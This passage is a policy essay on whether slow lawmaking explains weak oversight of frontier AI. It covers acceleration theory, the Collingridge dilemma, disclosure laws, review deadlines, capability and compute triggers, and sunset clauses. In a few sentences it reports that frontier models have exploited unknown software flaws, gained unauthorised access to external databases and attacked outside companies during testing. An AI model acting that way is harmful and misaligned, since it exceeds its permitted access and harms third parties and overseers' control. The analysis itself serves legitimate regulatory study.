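All these writers treat a difference in speed mainly as a problem, but the American political theorist William Connolly was more positive. A 2005 review of Scheuerman's book *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* lists Connolly among the thinkers who had already drawn attention to speed.

Connolly argued that people who long for a slower democracy tend to idealise the past. Where customs hardly change, a dominant group can present its religion or its view of women's place as natural and permanent. Rapid change and frequent contact with other ways of life make such claims harder to believe, and can help minorities win recognition for rights that earlier generations hadn't considered. Ogburn's example supports part of this argument, since decades of slow legal change benefited employers much more than injured workers.

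Connolly defended speed but accepted that it is dangerous in war, where leaders may have only minutes to decide. He also thought rapid change can frighten people into supporting movements that promise to restore a single national or religious identity. He wanted people to have opportunities to slow down and reflect without making society as a whole slow.

Connolly's argument answers nostalgia well but answers Scheuerman only in part. Faster contact between cultures may make citizens more tolerant without giving a parliament more time to examine a decree. Connolly is most convincing on how people come to question old habits, whereas Scheuerman is concerned with who makes binding decisions.

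Saward's *Slow Democracy* treats speed as one of the choices in designing democratic institutions. A parliament could, for example, pass an urgent measure in a week, set it to expire after six months, and use that time to debate a permanent law. This would reduce scrutiny at first and restore it later, though the government might ask to renew the temporary measure instead.

### What each theory predicts

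The theories often sound similar, but they lead to different predictions.

| Theorist | What the theory leads one to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ogburn | Technology usually changes first and laws follow | Many laws that arrive before the technology |
| Luhmann | Speeding up one system doesn't make the others keep pace | One system regularly controlling how another works |
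| Rosa | The gap between technology and democratic debate tends to widen | Legislatures that keep speeding up without losing scrutiny |
| Scheuerman | Executives gain most where conditions change fastest | Executives gaining just as much where little changes |
| Schmitt | Liberal democracy can't survive the need for emergency powers | Democracies that use such powers and keep their principles |

Scheuerman's prediction is the easiest to test fairly. Researchers could compare policy areas within one country, where the constitution and parties are the same. If speed matters, legislators should have delegated more power over financial markets than over inheritance, for instance. Researchers would also have to account for wars and the amount of money at stake.

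His own history shows why this comparison is necessary. Before the New Deal, American governors often used martial law to break strikes, usually to protect business. Speed is a poor explanation for that. Some later leaders may have declared economic emergencies for similar reasons and used lack of time as an excuse.

Ogburn and Rosa both expect the gaps to accumulate when technology changes quickly, but they suggest different remedies. Better forecasting and planning should shorten the next lag if Ogburn is right, whereas if Rosa is right, competition will keep driving technology forward and planners will probably fall behind again. Comparing how long a country took to regulate several similar technologies, some with advance planning and some without, would help show who is closer to the truth.

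### How to compare speeds

Researchers can compare the speed of a parliament with that of a laboratory only if they use a measure that has the same unit in both. A parliament that passes 50 laws a year isn't obviously faster or slower than a laboratory that publishes 50 papers. Researchers could instead measure how long a process takes, such as the time from a bill's introduction to its passage, or reaction time, the delay between an event and a response to it. They could also measure the half-life of what each system produces, which is the closest of the three to Rosa's idea of a shrinking present.

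The half-life is the time it takes for people to replace half of a set of things, such as products, laws or job skills. If they replace a constant share r of the remaining originals each year, the half-life h in years is:

h = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − r)

If a company replaced 20% of its remaining original products each year, half of the originals would be gone in about 3.1 years. If legislators replaced the relevant rules in the same way but at 5% a year, replacing half of them would take about 13.5 years.

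Even this measure can't show whether the difference matters. An old rule lengthens the half-life of the law whether it survives because people still want it, like a ban on murder, or because nobody has bothered to repeal it, as may be the case with a rule about telegraphs. Someone has to judge whether each rule is still useful.

New technologies may well spread faster than they used to, but a popular comparison exaggerates how much. The comparison, which Rosa cites from Thomas Hylland Eriksen, says that radio took 38 years to reach 50 million people, television 13 and the internet barely four. The world's population grew between these inventions, so 50 million people was a smaller share of it each time. The internet's figure also depends on a late starting date, since engineers connected the first computers of its predecessor, ARPANET, in 1969.

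### Does lag assume that law should follow technology?

Calling a law late implies that someone should have passed it earlier. Ogburn could date the end of his lag from the public record, but the beginning depended on when he thought compensation had become necessary. He believed that industry should bear part of the cost of the injuries it caused. An employer in 1870 could have accepted all his accident figures and still denied that the law was late.

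For this reason, critics called the concept subjective. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, it remained popular partly because it let social scientists appear impartial while they took sides. The objection is fair, but the concept is still useful because a researcher can state the goal openly, such as paying injured workers promptly, and then measure how long a country took to achieve it.

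Society can close a lag by changing a machine or how people work with it, as well as by adapting the law to the machine. Ogburn counted safety guards, rest periods and the speed of production among the possible adjustments to industrial accidents. Compensation laws made accidents more expensive for employers, which gave them a reason to make such changes. In a group of iron and steel plants, the accident rate fell by about half between 1912 and 1917. Ogburn accepted that the laws weren't the only cause, but the example shows how a law can influence a technology even when it comes late.

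### Is society really accelerating?

The evidence for acceleration is strongest in technology, where planes are faster than ships and computers process far more data than they did a few decades ago. The evidence is much weaker for society as a whole. In a research proposal on democracy and speed, van Kersbergen says that acceleration theory "lacks causal and empirical precision", citing Vostal. Rosa himself acknowledges that sociologists have no agreed way to define or measure social change.

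The feeling that life is speeding up isn't a good substitute for measuring its pace. Rosa (2003), in *Social Acceleration*, notes that people have described modern life as speeding up since at least the middle of the eighteenth century. He takes their repeated complaints as a sign that life has kept accelerating. The complaints could also mean that each generation compares its own busy years with a past it misremembers as calmer. Records of sleep, job changes and working hours would be better evidence than the complaints.

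Acceleration is also uneven. Rosa describes it as coming in waves that each meet resistance and partly reverse. Even a new technology can slow a process down if too many people use it at once, as when more cars congest a city and lower average speeds.

In a classification of 19 types of social change, which Rosa discusses, the historian Peter Laslett placed political change among the fastest, technical change in the middle and changes in social structure among the slowest. This reverses the usual ranking of technology as faster than politics. It makes some sense because voters can remove a government in a day, although its successor may then need years to pass a law.

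## Is slow lawmaking the real reason oversight is weak?

Slow lawmaking is one reason oversight of frontier AI is weak, but probably not the main one. The UK government has had a large majority since July 2024 and still had no frontier AI bill on its list of planned bills in September 2026. Some governments have also deliberately waited for evidence before choosing rules. A faster legislature helps mainly where politicians already agree on what they want, but it can also write mistakes into law before anyone notices them.

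### The pacing problem

Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, argue that the gap is growing because science and technology are speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower. In the book's introduction, Andrew Askland explains that the gap matters because legislators and judges who misunderstand the facts get bad results even when they apply good principles.

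The evidence that technology is speeding up includes Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every couple of years, but this doesn't show how much new law a country needs. The evidence that lawmaking is slowing down is more mixed, and scholars dispute how much American rule-making has slowed and why.

One of the book's best examples is really about drafting, not speed. In 1990, the US Congress set a scale of duties for states with polluted air and tied it to the ozone standard then in force. The same law required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that standard regularly. When the agency changed it in 1997, the scale no longer made sense. Congress could have avoided this by writing the law differently, without passing it any faster.

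Bengio and colleagues make the same basic claim about AI. The best systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law takes years to draft, negotiate and put into practice. But this is one of ten challenges they list for managing AI risks, along with unreliable tests, secrecy about training data, competition between companies and unclear liability. Most of these would remain even if legislators worked twice as fast.

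### The Collingridge dilemma

Even quick governments face a problem that David Collingridge described in 1980 (summarised in Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026, *The Moral Check*). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is very expensive.

The EU's first draft of the AI Act left out general-purpose models, an example of early ignorance. A few models are also now entrenched. Bengio and colleagues point out that these models support services in healthcare, finance and education, and that fixing a fault after deployment disrupts the organisations that rely on them.

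Speed matters here only if there is a period in which people know enough to act and can still act cheaply. Suppose the effects become clear at time K, the technology becomes entrenched at time E, and a law takes L years to pass and enforce. The law arrives in time if:

L ≤ E − K

If the effects of a technology become clear in year three and it is entrenched by year five, legislators have two years to act. California's SB 53 took 12 months, which would fit within that time, but the EU's AI Act took five years and three months. If the technology is entrenched before its effects are clear, no legislature is fast enough. Governments then have to learn about the effects earlier or keep the technology easier to change.

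### Gathering evidence first

In the evidence-first strategy, governments try to learn about risks earlier by starting with rules that reveal what developers know, and they write stricter rules once they understand those risks. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes two related practices. Some companies and governments commit to particular safety measures if new evidence of risk appears, so a developer can proceed until someone finds a problem. Others require a developer to provide evidence of safety before release, so the developer has to wait if nobody knows whether the system is safe.

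Ziosi and co-authors defend California's SB 53, which combines company disclosure with public verification, as this kind of strategy. Frontier companies hold much of the technical knowledge, and they can update their safety practices without waiting for legislators because the law doesn't prescribe those practices.

This defence depends heavily on verification, which is the less developed half. Ziosi and co-authors say that California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also think SB 53 should be followed by further rules, partly because AI may eventually automate AI research. Two of the contributors joined Anthropic and OpenAI after doing this work.

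Even with better verification, disclosure is also limited to the risks a company has looked for, and a company has little reason to look hard for risks that would delay its own products.

### Amodei's case for binding rules

In June 2026, Amodei argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure had been the right policy but was no longer enough. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or become dangerous by itself, but it didn't know what form these risks would take or how best to test for them. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma and thinks detailed rules written then would probably have created pointless paperwork and missed the most important dangers. Anthropic therefore supported the disclosure laws in California and New York, and later the Illinois law.

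He now considers the risks definite enough to regulate. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which he says proved that frontier models pose real dangers to computer security. He wants the United States to regulate these models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test them for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could block or reverse a release if the risk was unacceptable.

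The evidence-first standard supports this case much more strongly for cyberattacks than for the other risks. Amodei says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. The randomised trial of mid-2025 models didn't show that the models made novices competent at laboratory work. Amodei could fairly reply that a government can learn from a small cyberattack, whereas waiting for equally clear evidence about biological weapons might mean waiting for an epidemic.

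Amodei also has a commercial interest. His company, Anthropic, built the model he uses as evidence, and compulsory tests would probably cost it less than a competitor that does less testing. Ramzanali and Lenhart describe a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had privately given to lawmakers. The bill would have overridden state laws on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics doubted that the government would ever use its power to block a model, because the draft set such a high bar. Anthropic has promised to rewrite parts of it.

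The draft shows that a binding rule can require very little, though it doesn't refute Amodei's essay. Such a bill could also cut off the evidence that the state laws were meant to produce, unless Congress replaced those laws with equally demanding federal ones.

### What would show that it is time to switch?

Amodei identified his sign after it had appeared. Anyone who does this can find a reason to switch, or to keep waiting, whenever it suits them. A sign would be more useful if legislators agreed on it beforehand and people outside the company could check it.

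For cyberattacks, one sign could be independent tests showing that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software with little help. Ziosi and co-authors report that models have already found and exploited such flaws, and have gained unauthorised access to external databases. For biology, a sign could be a controlled trial in which novices with AI clearly outperform those with only the internet. A third possible sign is a company's own reports showing that it knew about a serious danger and released the model without dealing with it, because more disclosure wouldn't help in that case.

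The decision also depends on how much legislators expect to learn by waiting. Let h be the expected harm over the next year that a binding rule would prevent. Let q be the chance that another year of evidence would lead to a better rule, and M the lasting cost of adopting the worse rule now. Waiting is worthwhile only if:

h < qM

If M is 40 units of harm and q is 50%, waiting makes sense as long as it causes less than 20 units of harm. If q falls to 10%, that limit falls to 4. The case for a binding rule can therefore grow stronger without any increase in danger, because new evidence has become less likely to change what legislators would write.

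Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but incident reports give a rough idea of h. For q, one could check whether a year of disclosures has changed the main proposals. If legislators are still debating the same tests and powers as a year earlier, they are probably waiting for agreement rather than evidence.

### Several problems called "lag"

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the idea that law and technology are running a race. She divides the complaint that law lags behind into four problems, which can require different remedies. The table applies her categories to AI.

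| Problem | Older example | Example from frontier AI | Who can usually fix it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suitable law exists | Dangers to railway workers and nearby communities | No federal US law requires outside testing before release | The legislature |
| Nobody is sure how a law applies | Whether computer data counts as "writing" in the law on wills | Whether the EU's AI Act covers internal deployment | Courts, or an agency through guidance |
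| A law covers too much or too little | Discrimination laws that failed to protect people at risk of genetic disease | Export controls that barred harmless foreign users of Claude Fable 5 but not American attackers | The legislature, sometimes an agency |
| The reason for a law has disappeared | A ban on cancer-causing food additives that assumed such substances were rare | Duties that begin at release, on the assumption that little can go wrong earlier | The legislature |

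Slow lawmaking can still do harm, because three of these problems usually need a legislature to fix them. But her argument shows why calling for faster lawmaking is poor advice until someone has identified the problem. For example, the Commission could clear up much of the uncertainty about internal deployment by publishing guidance, without amending the AI Act.

In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses adds that most new technologies don't require the law to catch up, because existing law covers what people do with them. Murder is illegal whatever the weapon, and so is fraud committed with an AI model. Bengio and colleagues agree that criminal, contract and tort law (which lets injured people seek compensation) already apply to AI companies. But victims may struggle to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among the model's developer,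 the companies that build on it and the users.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) takes the idea much further. It argues that the general tools of the common law, which judges develop case by case, are the best way to govern new technology. On this view, special laws for new technology are brittle, discourage experiments and protect established companies.

History gives reasons for doubt. In Ogburn's example of cultural lag, American judges spent decades deciding factory accident cases under general rules that defeated most injured workers' claims. Courts can also be slower than legislatures. In 2001, a US appeals court ruled in the Microsoft antitrust case on conduct from six years earlier, which it said "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". General law works best when an identifiable person has suffered a harm that money can repair. It offers much less protection against a rare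 catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage.

### Laws that Congress never passed

Ramzanali and Lenhart blame weak oversight on a longer failure to pass laws suited to new technologies. They say the United States has stretched old laws to cover them instead. They call the result "regulatory debt," by analogy with "technical debt," the programmers' term for shortcuts that make later work harder.

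Their main example is privacy. In 1973, a government advisory committee recommended principles for handling personal data, including a ban on secret databases and a right for people to see and correct their records. Congress wrote these into the Privacy Act of 1974, but applied them only to federal agencies. It later passed narrow laws in response to particular scandals. In 1988, for example, it protected video rental records after a reporter obtained those of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee. Congress has still not passed a general privacy law for companies.

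Slow procedure is a bad explanation for a gap of more than 50 years. Congress passed legislation covering federal agencies the year after the committee's recommendation, and it acted on video rentals too. But it didn't want to impose the same principles on business, especially once both parties favoured deregulation in the late 1970s.

Ramzanali and Lenhart think this history leaves AI policy without foundations. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, has proposed a self-regulatory body for AI modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. But FINRA enforces securities law developed over nearly a century, and a government agency supervises it, while a similar body for AI would have no comparable law to enforce and no agency above it.

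They and Bennett Moses can both be right about old laws, though they seem to disagree. An old law may clearly apply to an AI company and still give officials too little information or power to control it. The EU is harder to explain with the debt theory, because it has had much broader privacy law than the United States for years and still had to postpone its high-risk AI rules when standards and supervisors weren't ready. Past laws can make new ones easier to write, but somebody still has to do the technical work.

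### Power and political will

Oversight can be slow and still be strong. Amodei says a new drug typically spends seven to eight years in the American or European regulatory system, which he thinks is too long. But drug regulators are powerful because a company can't sell a drug until they approve it. Reviews of AI models take days or weeks and are much weaker, because in most cases the developer can release the model anyway.

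Outside testers also lack power, because they depend on developers' goodwill for access. Quicker tests would let them do more in the time they get, but wouldn't give them a right to demand more time, see training data or publish without permission. Bengio and colleagues note that developers know what went wrong during training and how a model performed in internal tests, while policymakers often don't. They also warn that a company delaying a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one.

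A law could change all of this, so it matters that legislators haven't passed one. But even if the US Congress could pass any bill in a day, Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries would still have disagreed in September 2026 about whether the government should step in. Industry leaders are divided too. Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, privately told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

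Procedure and political will affect each other. A bill that must survive more votes gives its opponents more chances to stop it, and politicians may put less effort into a law they expect to be outdated when it takes effect. Faster procedure could therefore save some bills with narrow support. But the EU's experience suggests that the effect is limited. Once most of its institutions wanted to postpone the high-risk rules, they needed only 250 days to do it, using the same basic procedure that had taken more than three years for the original Act.

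### Rules that come too early

A quick law can also preserve a mistake for a long time. In 1958, the US Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists then thought such substances were rare. They later found that about half of all chemicals could cause cancer in animals at very high doses, and that most natural foods contained traces of potential carcinogens. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts said only Congress could change the law. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after passing it.

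The thresholds in current AI laws could become a similar mistake. The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations made sense when developers improved models mainly by training them with more computing power. Bengio and colleagues warn that the thresholds may now work less well because of inference-time scaling, in which a model uses more computing power while answering a question.

A rough calculation shows the problem. By a common approximation, training takes six operations for each parameter (a number the model learns) and each token (a piece of text, often part of a word). A model with 10^11 parameters that trains on 10^13 tokens therefore needs:

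6 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 6 × 10^24 operations

This training total is below the EU's threshold. To answer, the model uses about two operations per parameter for each token, so a 500-token answer needs 10^14 operations. If the model works through 50,000 tokens before it replies, it needs 10^16, a hundred times as many. It may then solve much harder problems, but its training total hasn't changed, so by default the law treats it as the same model.

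The error probably matters least for the largest companies' flagship models, which need so much training that they are likely to exceed the threshold. It matters more for smaller models that reach dangerous abilities by reasoning for longer. An organisation with a lot of hardware could also run a modest model with far more computing power than its developer used in tests.

Amodei's proposal of June 2026 still uses a computing threshold to decide which models need testing, even though he accepts that premature rules can miss the real risks. A threshold is practical because a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas nobody knows what a model can do until someone has tested it. It is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, as long as officials can also examine a model below the threshold when they have evidence that it is dangerous.

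## Can fixed regulatory cycles govern a field without cycles of its own?

Fixed cycles work better for reviewing the companies that build frontier models than for reviewing the models themselves. A regulator can check a developer's procedures once a year because those change slowly. But a set date for examining models, or a set number of days for each review, takes no account of how much a model has changed. Drug regulators, aviation authorities and financial auditors work to fixed periods, and Amodei holds up the regulation of aircraft and drugs as an example for AI. Those periods work because the things under review stay the same for long enough. Even in drug review, though, disputed evidence suggests that deadlines have led to worse decisions.

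### Drugs, aircraft and accounts

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviewing new drugs. In return, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets target dates for its decisions. In 2008 it aimed to decide 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. No law required it to meet these targets, but average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. The average was longer than the target partly because the FDA can meet a deadline by sending the company a list of problems with its application, and a new review period starts when the company resubmits.

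The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve the design of a new airliner before airlines can carry passengers in it. The manufacturer and the FAA first agree which safety standards apply, generally those in force on the day of the application. The manufacturer then shows through analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets them. An application for an airliner stays valid for five years. If the work takes longer, the manufacturer needs an extension or a new application, and may have to meet newer standards. The five-year period therefore limits how old the standards can be but doesn't set a deadline for the FAA.

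Financial audits follow the calendar most closely. A company closes its books on a fixed day each year, and a large listed company in the United States then has 60 days to file audited accounts. The auditor tests samples of transactions and controls, and gives an opinion on whether the accounts fairly represent the company's finances for that year. With annual accounts alone, investors could wait up to 14 months to hear about a bankruptcy, so companies must also report certain events within four business days.

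### What a fixed cycle needs

These systems depend on four conditions, which frontier models meet only in part.

| Condition | New drug | New airliner | Annual accounts | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The product stays the same | A substance, a dose and a stated use | A design in drawings and specifications | A year that has ended | The developer can change the model, its filters and its tools on any day |
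| The rules apply from a clear point | Before sale | Before carrying passengers | After the year ends | Staff may use a model months before customers do |
| Test methods last | Clinical trials | Airworthiness standards | Accounting rules | Some benchmarks last only months |
| The law can block sale | No sale without approval | No flights without a certificate | Regulators can suspend trading in the company's shares | Few laws block a release in advance |

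Drug manufacturers need approval for any major change, so a reviewer can assume that patients in five years will get the same tablet that volunteers took in the trials. But an AI developer can change a hosted model overnight. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations and written by two former government AI officials and a colleague, warns that certifying a system at one point in time fails if the system changes between measurements. Developers can partly solve this by freezing a version, as they already do for business customers who want predictable results, but the customer or developer can still connect the frozen model to new tools.

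The FDA also approves a drug for a particular illness. Doctors can prescribe it for other purposes, but reviewers have a specific benefit to weigh against the side effects. People use a frontier model for tasks as different as homework and software security, so a reviewer has no single benefit to weigh against the risks.

A drug can harm people before approval too, but they are mostly volunteers in trials that the FDA oversees. As the earlier sections showed, an AI developer's staff can use a new model for months before release, and models under test have attacked outside companies. A review that starts when a developer applies for release would miss both.

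Test methods are a harder problem. The FDA has required controlled trials since the 1960s, whereas there is no settled science of assessing frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article. The corrected version of FrontierMath Tier 4 stayed useful for about three months. If a regulator had chosen it at the start of a ten-month review, it would have stopped being useful with about seven months left.

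Congress could create a legal bar to sale, but it can't make test methods last or keep models from changing. Copying the drug system's deadlines would therefore leave out most of what makes that system work.

### Decisions made just before a deadline

In March 2008, Daniel Carpenter of Harvard University and two colleagues published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on whether deadlines affect the quality of drug reviews. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its target date with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later had a severe safety problem, defined as receiving a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest, or leaving the market.

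The study first reported problems with 14% of the drugs approved near the deadline and 3% of the others. After the FDA pointed out mistakes in the data, Carpenter admitted omitting four or five black box warnings but said the FDA's records had missed some too. His corrected figures for approvals from 1993 to 2005 showed problems with 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

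These percentages correspond to about 13 drugs near the deadline and 11 others. The difference is ten percentage points, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 18 points. If the warnings for four of the 13 drugs were counted in error, the interval would include zero and the difference would no longer be statistically significant.

The difficulty of some drugs could also explain the pattern. Difficult drugs take longer to review, so the FDA might decide on them near the deadline and find more problems with them later, even without rushing. In that case, removing the deadline would do little for safety.

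Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) returned to the question with more detailed data. They found that decisions clustered before the deadlines, and that drugs approved then had more market withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed this result in *Time Enough for Safety*. Lanthier and Nardinelli had also signed the FDA's reply to the 2008 study, so both sides have a position to defend.

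Better evidence comes from calendar dates that have no obvious connection to how difficult a drug is to review. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that regulators around the world approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and before major national holidays. Drugs approved at those times were associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. Companies might time some applications to the calendar, but that is a weaker explanation for the increase at the end of ordinary months.

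ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025) uses a newer economic study of the FDA to argue that regulators can speed up approvals while keeping them safe. This is compatible with the other findings, because a deadline can make an agency rush the end of a review, while changing how the agency works can save time throughout.

The evidence suggests that deadlines probably affect the timing of regulators' decisions and may plausibly make some decisions worse. The effect on AI reviews could be larger. The FDA's targets are months long, and a drug stays off the market if the agency misses one. Under the 30-day review proposed in Congress, the developer might release the model anyway if reviewers missed the deadline, so they would have even more reason to finish on time with whatever evidence they had.

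### A queue with five developers

A deadline also depends on how many reviews an agency can run at once. Suppose five developers each submit a model every 8 weeks, and each review takes one team 30 days.

1. Each developer submits 365 / 56 = 6.5 models a year, so the agency receives about 32.6.
2. If every review starts on the day the model arrives, an average of 5 × 30 / 56 = 2.7 reviews are open at any time.
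3. One team can finish 365 / 30 = 12.2 reviews a year, so two teams can finish about 24.3.
4. The backlog therefore grows by 32.6 − 24.3 = 8.3 models a year.

After one year, a newly submitted model would wait about four months for its review to start. Its developer would have submitted two more models by then.

If the law sets a deadline, the agency can't let models wait like this. Without more staff, it could leave a quarter of the models unexamined or cut each review to 2 × 56 / 5 = 22.4 days. The shorter reviews would let two teams keep up but would remove a quarter of the testing time. Neither choice would show up in statistics on how often the agency met its deadline.

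A third team would raise capacity to 36.5 reviews a year, which is more than enough on average. But developers don't space their releases evenly. If all five submitted a model on the same day, three reviews would start at once and the other two developers would wait 60 days for their results, because their reviews couldn't start for the first 30. To guarantee everyone a result in 30 days, the agency would need five teams, each reviewing models only 54% of the time. The teams could spend the rest building new tests, but legislators would have to accept paying for teams that often looked idle.

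The Cato Institute's *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, a brief based on the study by Cohen and co-authors, suggests two remedies for rushed drug approvals. Regulators could spread approvals more evenly over time, or put some drugs approved in busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before the final decision. An AI regulator could adapt the holding tank, though only for hosted models, by restricting a model from a busy fortnight to a limited group of customers until a second team had checked it.

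### Approving changes in advance

The FDA already has a way to regulate AI products that keep changing. Normally, the maker of an approved medical device needs a new approval for any change that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has let manufacturers include a change plan in their original application. The plan describes the changes they intend to make, how they will test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

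Suppose a program looks for tumours on chest X-rays. Its maker might get permission to retrain it on new images, as long as it still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a test set that the developers haven't seen. If the updated program finds 92%, the maker can install it straight away. If it finds 88%, or the maker wants the program to diagnose heart disease as well, the permission doesn't cover the change.

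When the FDA approves the plan, it decides how much change to allow, but the manufacturer decides whether each later update fits. A manufacturer could exploit this by writing a vague plan, by splitting a large change into several permitted ones, or by testing repeatedly until an update passes by luck. Inspectors can catch some of this by checking the test records.

A frontier developer could use such a plan for its safeguards. For example, a regulator might let the developer update a cybersecurity filter every week, provided the filter still blocked a fixed share of attacks in a secret test. The method works much less well for new models, because a developer can't list in advance how their abilities will change. Training meant to improve a model's coding may also improve its hacking, and a plan that allowed "better coding" would also permit the improvement in hacking.

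Aviation shows how much can depend on describing a change honestly. The FAA decides whether a modified aircraft needs a new certificate or only an amendment to the old one, but it relies heavily on information from the manufacturer. Boeing's 737 MAX flew under an amendment to a certificate from 1967. In 2021, after two crashes had killed 346 people, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about new software that could push the plane's nose down.

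### Triggers based on capability or computing power

An event trigger starts a review when a specified event occurs, regardless of the date. AI companies already use triggers in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the 12 policies it examined contained capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards. Eight of the policies set conditions for halting a model's development.

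OpenAI's policy, for example, treats a model as "High" risk in biology or chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help to create a known threat. OpenAI measures that help against the tools available in 2021. This is a good choice because a fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as models improve.

Companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed these thresholds. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds, but lets them choose the definitions. The EU's Code of Practice is slightly stricter. According to METR, it asks developers to set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, so there should always be another threshold to cross.

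A developer could avoid setting off a capability trigger by adopting a high bar for what counts as "meaningful" help, or by testing the model with a weak scaffold. Only seven of the 12 policies in METR's comparison included a commitment to test a model's full abilities. A developer could also put off reaching a conclusion. American companies can do something similar with cyberattacks, which they must report to investors within four business days of deciding that the attack is material. They must not delay that decision unreasonably, but "unreasonably" is also open to interpretation.

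An outside tester could reduce these problems by running the trigger tests. A trigger test only has to establish whether a closer look is worthwhile, so a full examination isn't needed each time. The test should err towards false alarms, because a false alarm takes up a few weeks of work, while a missed danger may go unexamined until someone exploits it.

Triggers based on training compute are harder to dispute, because a regulator can check the developer's figure against computing records. But a company can stay under a limit without giving up much ability, for instance by training a small model on the answers of a much larger one. Compute limits can also miss important modifications. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. A company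 that uses 30% doesn't take them on, even if its changes make the model much better at hacking.

Compute triggers work best at the start of a large training run, before there is a model to test. Capability triggers are better once the model exists, because they depend on what it can do, regardless of how the developer achieved it.

### Reassessment at set intervals

Some AI rules combine triggers with a calendar. Under version 2.2 of its scaling policy, which METR lists as current in December 2025, Anthropic would fully assess a model that was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model could qualify through a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) or through six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements accumulated since that assessment.

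The six-month rule dealt with a weakness of counting compute, because many small improvements to an existing base model can add up to a large one. But Anthropic estimated effective compute itself, so it also decided whether a change was large enough. If it had estimated an increase of 3.8 times, outsiders would have had little chance of showing that the true figure was 4.2.

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and now publishes periodic reports on the risks from its models. It published one that month, and METR later reviewed another that covered the models the company had on 15 July. Anthropic released three flagship models between those dates. A periodic report can cover several models at once, including those in internal use, and shows how risks have built up, but it is no substitute for testing each of the three before release.

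Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must send the Commission's AI Office a report on a model with systemic risk when they put it on the market. For their most capable models, they must update the report at least every six months. They must update it sooner if they have reason to think their argument for the model's safety no longer holds, for instance because they have given the model new tools or because of a serious incident.

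The code lets a developer skip the six-month update if the model hasn't changed, or if the developer will release a more capable one within a month. The second exception saves effort on a model that is about to be surpassed. But developers often keep selling older models, and a company that releases a model every 48 days will frequently have a successor due within a month. It could time its releases so that it rarely had to update a report on an older model. The successor would need its own report, so the skipped update matters mainly if customers keep finding new uses for the older model.

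The developer first judges whether a model has changed or its safety argument has failed. Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand the evidence behind that judgement. The Office would learn of mistakes sooner if developers had to send it a short monthly log of changes, including those they considered minor.

### Laws with an expiry date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless legislators renew it. The FDA's user fees are subject to one, so Congress has to renew them every five years, and the FDA negotiates new review targets with the industry each time. The next renewal is due in 2027. Because the fees pay many of the reviewers' salaries, legislators have a strong reason not to let them lapse.

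Other laws have less protection against lapsing. Congress banned the sale of many semi-automatic "assault weapons" in 1994 for ten years, and the ban ended in 2004 because legislators didn't renew it. A sunset clause lets legislators decide whether enough has changed, but it favours the side that wants the law to end, because the law expires if legislators do nothing. Opponents of an AI law would only have to block a renewal vote until the law expired, or could demand concessions in return for renewing it.

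A law with no expiry date can outlast the assumptions behind it. Congress banned cancer-causing food additives in 1958 and didn't narrow the ban until 1996, when it exempted pesticide residues. The rest of the ban still applies. With a ten-year sunset clause, Congress would have had to vote on renewing it in 1968, 1978 and 1988.

For AI, legislators could let only the details expire. A law might make the duty to test powerful models permanent but let its computing threshold lapse after two years. If Congress didn't agree on a new number, an agency would set one. Developers would then gain nothing from a deadlocked Congress, and the threshold wouldn't stay in force for decades just because nobody had found time to change it.

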